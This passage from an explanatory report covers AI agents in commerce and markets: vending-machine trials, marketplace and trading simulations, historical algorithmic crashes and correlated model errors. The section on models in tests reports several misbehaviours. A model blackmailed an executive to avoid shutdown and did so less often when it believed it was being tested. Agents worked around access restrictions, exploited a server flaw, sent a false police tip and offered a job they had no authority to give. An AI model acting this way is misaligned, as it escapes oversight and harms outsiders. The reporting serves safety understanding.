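Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds. According to Anthropic, the manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

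Some of the new failures were legal mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new manager. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was now chief executive, and the people running the trial had to step in.

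These events would be easy to simulate now that they have happened, but the first version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench did not include an onion contract because nobody had thought of one. The second version, which drew on the company's experience with real machines, added suppliers who try to cheat the agent and customers who demand refunds.

Anthropic's staff tried harder to trick the agent than people in an ordinary office would have, but a business open to the public also meets people who want something for nothing, and they may want something more valuable than a tungsten cube. The models in these trials are now old, and their successors may well avoid many of the same mistakes.

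Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. In its first two weeks it placed large orders that the shop didn't need and made mistakes in employees' schedules. The scheduling mistakes could not have come up in the office shop, which had no employees. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) describes a similar café, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, and adds that Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers.

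### Markets with agents on both sides

The shop had one agent among many people. If shoppers and sellers both use agents, some problems will arise only between the agents, and testing one agent at a time can't reveal them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a mostly Microsoft team, describes a simulated market built to look for such problems. In this market, a customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, receive proposals and pay.

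In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulation, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better quality. InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025) reports that the agents could also be manipulated.

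The experiment usefully revealed the bias towards first proposals without harming real diners, but it can't show how real restaurants would respond once they learned of it. They might shift spending from food to faster replies, or a platform might hold back all proposals for a minute so that speed no longer mattered. The researchers could calculate the best possible result only because they had invented the customers and specified what each one wanted. Nobody has that information in a real market, so a platform might run for years without noticing that its agents were choosing badly.

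### Simulated traders

Economists also use LLMs as simulated traders, sometimes as cheap substitutes for people and sometimes to find out how AI would trade. Henning and colleagues (2025) tried them in a classic laboratory experiment. People in this experiment tend to bid an asset's price far above its true value before it crashes, even though they know that value. The LLMs mostly kept the price near the true value, and their strategies varied less than people's. A later paper on simulated traders describes such markets as "too rational" compared with human subjects. A regulator who tested a new rule on these traders might see a calm market, approve the rule, and then get a bubble when people traded under it.

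Other simulations do produce bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) instructed LLMs to act as different types of trader in a simulated share market. Depending on the mix of types, the market had bubbles, reacted too little to news or settled near the true value. The traders followed their instructions even when this lost them money. The stability of a simulated market may therefore depend mainly on what the designer told the traders to do. This limits what researchers can learn from simulations about real AI traders, whose instructions are usually secret.

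The simulated market was also simpler than a real one in ways that matter for stability. In one example, an agent divides an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5%, concludes that the share is worth $28, and offers to sell at $29.50 while the price is $29. Real investors disagree about future dividends, which is a large part of why they trade. Because LLMs were too slow to trade in real time, Lopez-Lira let them trade in rounds and processed their orders in random sequence. On a live exchange, the faster of two equal orders goes first, so firms compete on speed.

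The later paper, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), examined whether LLMs change their trading style as theory predicts. Technical traders, who look for patterns in past prices, tend to amplify booms and busts, while fundamental traders, who study a company's accounts, tend to steady prices. The researchers simulated 32 agents trading five American shares through 2024, with a chance to switch style every ten trading days. For each of four traits, they gave the trait to half of the agents and compared them with the other half, using four different models.

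| Trait | What agents with the trait should do | Models that fitted the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep their style after a loss | 4 of 4 |
| Herding | Switch to the style that most agents use | 1 of 4 |
| Sensitivity to relative returns | Switch to the style that has earned more | 1 of 4 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Become fundamental traders when prices stray from value | 0 of 4 |

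Even the two isolated successes are doubtful. Each had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that luck alone would produce a result at least that strong 4% of the time. Among the twelve comparisons that don't involve loss aversion, two or more would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck about 12% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. The last row matters most for studying crashes, because traders who return to fundamentals when prices drift away from them help end bubbles. The models were also small or fairly old, and newer ones might do better.

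The bigger limitation is that these agents traded at prices recorded in 2024. Their orders could not move the market, so the simulation leaves out the feedback between forecasts and prices. Hadfield and Koh add that small differences between AI agents and people can grow when many of them interact, and that few tests measure how agents behave in groups.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and its partners launched Project Logos in June 2026 to try to fill part of this gap. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare LLMs with simple rule-based portfolio managers under controlled conditions, and look for what strengthens or weakens their tendency to make the same decisions at the same time. The BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds that the team will study behaviour under stress and ways to influence it. The launch material lists questions and planned outputs,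 including a report, but no results. The comparison should show where LLMs depart from the rules in older economic models, but finding out whether they would trade the same way with clients' money would also take data from live portfolios.

### Models that behave differently in tests

People usually know when they are in an experiment, and some behave better as a result. LLMs can also pick up signs that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut them down, and gave them emails revealing his affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so something else about the runs could explain part of the difference. If believing it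 was in a test did make the model behave better, a test that a model recognises will make it look safer than it is.

A model can also mistake live systems for a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real organisations' systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As a result, an action that would have been harmless in a simulation did real harm. Anthropic then built a safeguard, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person.

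### Tests that take effect in the world

Some tests use the live internet on purpose, because copies of websites lack much of what an agent will meet on real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did on real sites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier security incidents.

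Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Some persistence could be useful in an office, but it's hard to tell how much is too much from a test where every obstacle is fake.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic almost twelve weeks later. They found it marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

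Anthropic was running a test, but the form reached the police website just as it would have from a customer's agent. A test with live internet access is therefore operational use. It needs the same limits and monitoring as any other deployment, and perhaps more, because testers often work with models that have not been fully checked.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like customers' actual use of the model, so some failures may first appear with customers. A small live trial can avoid part of this trade-off if the people the model deals with have agreed to take part. Anthropic's staff knew that an AI was running their shop, whereas the Philadelphia police had not agreed to be part of a test.

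## What did earlier automated trading do to markets?

Because tests leave out so much, systems that have run live for years may be a better guide to what can go wrong. Trading has the longest history of such systems. Investors have let fixed rules and computer programs decide when to buy and sell since the 1980s, and exchanges keep detailed records of the trades. Most of these programs followed simple rules, and few people would call them AI. They contributed to heavy losses in October 1987, August 2007, May 2010 and August 2012, through a different mechanism each time.

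### October 1987: selling because prices fell

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%, still its worst day in percentage terms. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy meant to let a pension fund gain from any rise in the market but lose no more than, say, 5% in a fall. Funds used a formula to decide how much to sell after prices dropped and how much to buy back after they rose. They usually sold index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when shares fall.

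This can work for one small fund, because other investors will buy what it sells. But by 1987 firms were using the strategy on $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and the formulas they followed led them all to sell at the same time. If each fall triggers sales that cause another fall half as large, an initial 1% drop grows to a total of 2%, just as the bank's forecast of 10 defaults grew to 20. If each further fall is 80% as large as the last, the total is 5%.

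The Brady Commission, which President Reagan set up to investigate the crash, found that by the Friday before it the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that more selling was coming and tried to sell first. On the Monday the funds sold about $4 billion more in futures.

Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but it's hard to say by how much. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 countries and found that markets with computerised trading fell no more that month than markets without it. The selling was also only partly automated, since people read the formula's output and phoned in the orders.

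### August 2007: many funds leaving the same trades

Twenty years later, a group of hedge funds lost heavily in a week that began fairly well for the share market. The funds used programs to buy shares that looked cheap by statistical measures and to sell short those that looked expensive, borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund with equal amounts on both sides should gain or lose little when the whole market rises or falls.

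But suppose one of these funds needs cash quickly. It sells its "cheap" shares, which pushes their prices down, and buys back its "expensive" ones, which pushes theirs up. Every fund with a similar portfolio loses on both sets of shares. Some of them then cut their positions too, which pushes the prices further in the same directions.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed the week by applying a simple strategy of this type to historical prices. It lost almost 7% from 7 to 9 August and regained nearly 6% on the 10th, but the rebound helped only funds that still held their positions. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its returns would have lost about a quarter of its money in the three days before the rebound.

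Khandani and Lo thought one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. They inferred this from prices because they could not see any fund's holdings. If they are right, every program may have worked as designed, and a fund that checked only its own program would have found nothing wrong.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US share trading and futures respectively, investigated the next episode together. Their staffs released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

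Shares had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. In the afternoon a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of similar size.

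This rule is flawed because volume can rise without any new buyers. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then trade those contracts among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

The timeline below mostly follows the regulators' findings, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). The Accenture prices come from a different paper with the same main title, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

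| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts to sell. |
| 2:41 | E-mini prices begin a fall of more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. |
| 2:45:13 | Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level early that day. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
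| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. E-mini prices steady and then rise. |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture shares fall from $39.98 to one cent, then return to $39.51. |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are almost back to where they were before the drop. |

At their lowest, the main share indices were 9% to 10% below their opening levels. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, because the firms that normally bought and sold them had paused their programs or withdrawn. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, such as one cent for Accenture. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that had taken place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Aldrich and colleagues point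 out that someone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would not have known that any of this had happened.

### Why experts still disagree about the cause

The regulators' staffs blamed a very large sale in a market that was already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) likewise concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The sale can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. The full order was just 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. CME Group, which runs the exchange and had an obvious interest in defending it, maintained that its futures market had kept absorbing orders in an orderly way. It noted that E-mini prices moved within a much narrower range at the height of the trouble than the prices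 of a large fund that tracks the same index.

Kirilenko and colleagues help explain why buyers were so scarce. They used a record of every completed E-mini trade over four days, including the accounts on both sides, to identify 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers. The high-frequency traders' programs trade very often but hold few contracts at any time. The market makers also earn money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers throughout the day. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have taken on an order for 75,000.

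Unlike the market makers, the high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded when prices collapsed. But their usual trading could still do harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. This fits the regulators' view, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, that such trading did not cause the crash but may have made it worse.

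Five years later the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 findings had not mentioned, of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao had used software to place four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and move them as the price moved, so that other traders could see the orders but hardly ever fill them. The CFTC alleged that he had done this continuously for more than two hours before the steep fall, putting close to $200 million of downward pressure on prices, and had contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

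Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. In a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted that he had successfully manipulated E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The admission is good evidence that he moved prices that day, but it doesn't establish that the crash wouldn't have happened without him. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

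Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They used the E-mini's order data, recorded to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no relation to later price changes. They sided with the regulators' original explanation. However, they conceded that nobody can now rule out that some firm's program reacted to his orders.

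A rival explanation has little to do with any one seller. *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), a third paper with that title, suggests that the links between markets failed. Normally, if the same asset is cheaper in one market than in another, arbitrageurs buy it in the first and sell it in the second. Without arbitrageurs, a seller can reach only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices in different venues moved apart just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

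The cause of the recovery is also disputed. It is usually attributed to the five-second pause, because prices began to recover right afterward. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later, and that the recovery also came just after a 90-second rule caused those reports to be labeled "delayed". Traders may have stayed away until they could tell which prices were out of date.

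The records are unusually complete, but each set has gaps. Kirilenko and colleagues could see who traded but not the orders that never led to a trade, including most of Sarao's. Aldrich and colleagues could see such orders but not who had placed them. Neither team had the code of the programs running that day, and nobody can rerun the day with Sarao or the fund company removed. These explanations could all be partly true.

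### Knight Capital: old code and a missing limit

The cause of Knight Capital's losses is much clearer. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and on 1 August 2012 its software turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but did not delete. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

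In July 2012 Knight installed new code and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it went on sending orders long after customers had their shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those run Power Peg too.

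In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The most important missing control was an automatic block on new orders once Knight's total exposure passed a set limit. Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. Managers saw the position grow on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them.

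Perrow might have called this a normal accident, since an old function, a moved counter and a missed server combined in a way nobody had planned. But the SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight had reviewed its controls. The review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order program failed. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

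Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other investors got better or worse prices as a result, but the rest of the market kept working. Most of the damage fell on Knight, which merged with a rival the following year.

### What automated trading does on ordinary days

Automation has also made trading cheaper on thousands of days without such episodes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 paper by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld on whether algorithmic trading improves liquidity. They looked at the spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share at the same moment. If a share costs $20.02 to buy and sells for $20.00, an investor who buys and immediately sells it loses two cents.

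Hendershott and his co-authors studied algorithmic trading using a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. The exchange began to update its quotes automatically, which helped trading programs, and did so for some shares earlier than others. Simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading would have been misleading, because traders may use programs more for shares that are already cheap to trade. After the change, spreads narrowed for large companies' shares, and quotes reflected new information better. The researchers found no clear benefit for small companies. Share prices were mostly rising in the years they studied, and they left open whether the benefits would survive in a turbulent market.

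The later evidence on turbulent markets is mixed. High-frequency traders kept trading during the Flash Crash. Their share of E-mini volume fell from 34% on the previous three days to 29%, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual. A 2018 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq exchange tended to trade against a sudden price move when it affected one share, which steadies the price, but with the moves when several shares moved sharply at once. If that holds generally, these firms use up liquidity when a problem spreads, although they supply it when the problem is local.

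Human dealers were hardly more dependable. In October 1987 many of those who traded Nasdaq shares stopped answering their phones.

### Forced selling in October 2025

A more recent case of automatic selling comes from cryptocurrency markets. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 within the day. Many traders had borrowed to bet on higher prices. Someone who buys $100,000 of Bitcoin with $90,000 of borrowed money loses all of her own $10,000 if the price falls by 10%. To protect the lender, the exchange's software sells her Bitcoin shortly before that point without asking her. The sale lowers the price a little, which brings the next borrower closer to a forced sale.

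The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded. The closures affected over 1.6 million traders. The $19 billion includes the borrowed part of each position, so the traders' own losses were smaller.

USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar, also fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own prices, so it closed positions based on the lower price. It later paid about $283 million in compensation.

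Selling led to more selling, much as it had in 1987. But the funds of 1987 could hold back, and they sold far less than their formulas called for, while an exchange's liquidation software sells automatically. The tariff threat started the fall and forced sales deepened it, although it's hard to measure how much each contributed.

### Have AI agents caused a crash?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a market crash to AI agents. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because they still control little money. Very few British financial firms let them execute trades, and Robinhood's agentic accounts are a tiny part of the American market. Agents would also be hard to identify as the cause of a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer from trading patterns which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders, and similar records would not show whether an LLM had chosen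 a trade.

LLM agents differ from the programs in these episodes in ways that could help or hurt. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes agents that read market news, store past experience and learn from the results of their trades. Such an agent might notice that a price of one cent for Accenture makes no sense, which the programs of 2010 could not do. But it can also act on a false story. False stories moved markets before LLMs existed. In 2000 a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, and American shares fell briefly in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

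Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave the Emulex press release and an invented headline to three recent LLMs that each managed a single shareholding. All three sold everything. Wang and Saxena then put agents that decided the same way into a simulated market. With 400 of these agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without any attack, adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%.

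The second result works the same way as portfolio insurance, with an LLM in place of the formula. Both results depend heavily on the set-up. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order after the headline, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. Real agents would hold different shares, follow different instructions and react at different speeds. The number 400 also can't be applied to a real exchange, where the effect would depend on how much the agents owned and how many other investors were ready to buy.

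LLMs are probably still too slow to take part in trading like that in the 14 seconds before the pause in 2010. They could more easily cause losses like those of August 2007, which built up over three days because funds had independently arrived at similar positions.

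## What happens when many firms rely on the same models and suppliers?

Firms that use AI are likely to have even more in common than the hedge funds of August 2007. Only a few companies make the most capable LLMs, and third parties already supply over half of the AI systems that British financial firms rate as highly material. If firms' systems make decisions in similar ways, the firms may make the same mistake at the same time, even if every system is working properly. A fault at a supplier can also stop all of its customers' systems at once, regardless of how similar their decisions are.

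### Why more agents may not cancel out errors

The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because overestimates offset underestimates. The more similar people's errors are, the less they offset each other.

Suppose N trading agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's errors average zero over time and have variance σ², the average squared error. Any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all the agents make the same error.

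To get the variance of the agents' average error, add the variances of all N errors to the covariances between them, and divide by N². Each of the N variances is σ². Each agent also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1) covariances in total. So the variance of the average error is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term with N in it comes from the agents' separate errors and shrinks towards zero as more agents join. The other term, ρσ², comes from errors they share. If a thousand agents all value a share $2 too high because they read the same wrong earnings figure, their average is also $2 too high.

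*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates these quantities for LLMs that trade shares. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging more models could not bring it below 0.010. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives a ρ of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with shared errors | Worth how many independent agents |
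|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0100 | 2.1 |

So even a large group of these agents is only about as informative as two independent ones. A firm that has ten agents check each other's work gets little more than a second opinion. In a market, the total error matters more than the average error, because the agents' orders add up. With 100 agents, the combined mistaken order is typically about seven times as large as it would be if their errors were independent.

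### How alike are the models?

Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 invented trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five responses to each scenario. They then removed the part that the price gap explained, since buying an underpriced share helps correct its price, and measured how similar the remainders were for each of the 21 pairs of models.

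The more capable two models were on general tests unrelated to trading, the more similar their remainders were. After the researchers controlled for capability, two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. If that is right, a regulator can't do much about shared errors by telling firms to buy from different suppliers.

The estimate has some weaknesses. The remainder includes the response to trends and analysts' views, so it isn't always an error, and good models might respond alike because they all interpret these correctly. A weak model's responses are also more erratic, which alone would make it resemble other models less. Finally, a single trading agent would show some of the randomness that averaging over five tries removes. That randomness would raise each agent's variance without changing the shared part, so a crowd of real agents may be worth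 somewhat more than two.

The finding about suppliers is the least certain. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If seven of them were included, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, which is too few to rule out much.

Other research supports the link with capability. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 LLMs by Elliot Kim and others, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, this would happen a third of the time by chance. Shashwat Goel and others found that this kind of agreement also grows with capability. But Kim's team attributed it partly to shared architectures, which suggests that a firm can benefit somewhat from choosing models with different designs.

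### When all the agents read the same news

Shared reasoning can help a market if the reasoning is sound. Ross and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 two thirds of the way through. Copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell with the balance of orders.

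Prices followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced noise traders. When only LLMs traded, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored highest of the three on general tests but corrected prices least, because it traded most cautiously.

In further tests, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and mixed, and the LLMs still did better than the noise traders. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the agents' estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error then rose with the share of LLMs in the market, and reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone.

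Suppose the true value has just jumped to $120 while the price is still $100. The correct trade is to buy, but an agent that thinks the $120 figure is 25% too high puts the value at $96, so it sells. Since every agent has read the same commentary, they all sell. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was mixed.

This test was harsh because every agent read the same false claim eight times a round and no one in the market knew it was false. In a real market, an investor who knew that the share was worth $120 could buy it cheaply from the agents, which would help correct the price. Real news reports also rarely agree this closely, although Wang and Saxena's simulated agents crashed a market after only one fake headline.

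The market simulation also doesn't test the claim that more capable models are riskier because they are more alike, which rests on the 64 scenarios. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the agents were nearly identical by design.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

People often herd, meaning they copy others instead of using their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs do the same. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals.

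In this experiment, traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The professionals followed their own signal, buying on good news and selling on bad, in 51% of decisions. In another 12% they would have made the same trade whatever the signal. The four LLMs followed their own signal in 97% of decisions and never ignored it to follow the crowd.

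Hansen and Lee concluded that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But their analysis of the models' reasoning makes this less reassuring, because in one round a model avoided herding by overlooking useful evidence. Four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, ignoring the other trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth about 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so a trader should have bought either way.

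When Hansen and Lee told the models to make the most profitable decisions, they herded in 47% of cases. Such herding is rational for each trader and can make prices more accurate. But traders who follow the crowd keep their own signals out of the market, so an early mistake can last longer. Firms that deploy trading agents will presumably tell them to make money, and newer models may work out the value of other people's trades without prompting.

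The experiment also tests something different from Ross and colleagues' scenarios. Hansen and Lee's agents received separate signals, so agents that relied on them often made different trades. Two agents that use the same model to read the same news article have no separate signals, so they will tend to make the same trade even if neither pays attention to the other. Hansen and Lee treat reliance on similar models as a separate source of correlated behaviour.

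One variation of the experiment used red for good news and green for bad. In that version, 51% of decisions fitted the agent's own signal, down from 99% with the usual colours, and a quarter of all decisions were plainly wrong. The models had probably learned to associate green with good and red with bad from text written by people. Developers train many models on much of the same text, so a quirk of this kind could affect many of them at once.

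### When well-behaved models join a bubble

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) placed 15 LLMs in a market where forecasters do better by predicting what the others predict. Six forecasters predict an asset's price for 50 periods. The price in each period is their average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05, so it is 60 if everyone forecasts 60. The feedback e from the earlier loan example is about 0.95 here, close to the limit of 1. The price drifts back towards 60 if forecasters repeat the last price, but it can climb to many times 60 if they respond to a rise by predicting a bigger one.

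The researchers defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In markets with six copies of one model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and four of those did so every time. With three other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. In the original experiment, people produced bubbles in five of six markets.

A market with several different models can still have bubbles. One with six models had them in about half of its 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles on their own. Some of the bubbles began after 25 calm periods.

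GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at 60 among copies of themselves, but in a market with five trend-followers, both began to follow the trend after staying at 60 lost them money. Gemini tried to anticipate the others' predictions and earned about 38% more than they did. It also increased price swings, while GPT-5 Mini reduced them and earned less.

Saxena and colleagues found that variety does not guarantee stability, and that a model can add to a bubble because it is good at making money. But their market was built to make forecasts come true, it contained only six forecasters, and nobody could bet on a fall in price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that changing the agents' prompts can strengthen or weaken the behaviors that cause bubbles, so a regulator might one day care about the wording of prompts as well as the choice of model.

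### What nobody has measured

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research on LLM trading agents and found no study that had measured herding among agents trading in live markets.

Researchers can already measure whether traders are acting alike. One standard measure is how far the traders in a company's shares lean towards buying or selling, compared with trading overall. For example, if half of all trades by fund managers in a quarter are purchases, but 80 of the 100 funds that traded one company's shares bought them, the funds were probably copying each other or reacting to the same news. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations, but both behaviours put pressure on the price. To apply it to AI agents, researchers would need to know which accounts the agents control and, ideally,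 which models they use.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe a test on live market data in which models traded in distinct, stable styles, which would keep ρ down. But they also cite research in which most models preferred shares in technology firms and large companies, and in which models copied any analyst rating in the text, even an invented one. The ρ of 0.48 is therefore best read as an estimate for one set of models and scenarios. Nobody knows its value for the agents that trade real money, and it may be higher during a panic, when everyone reads the same few stories.

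### Faster bank runs

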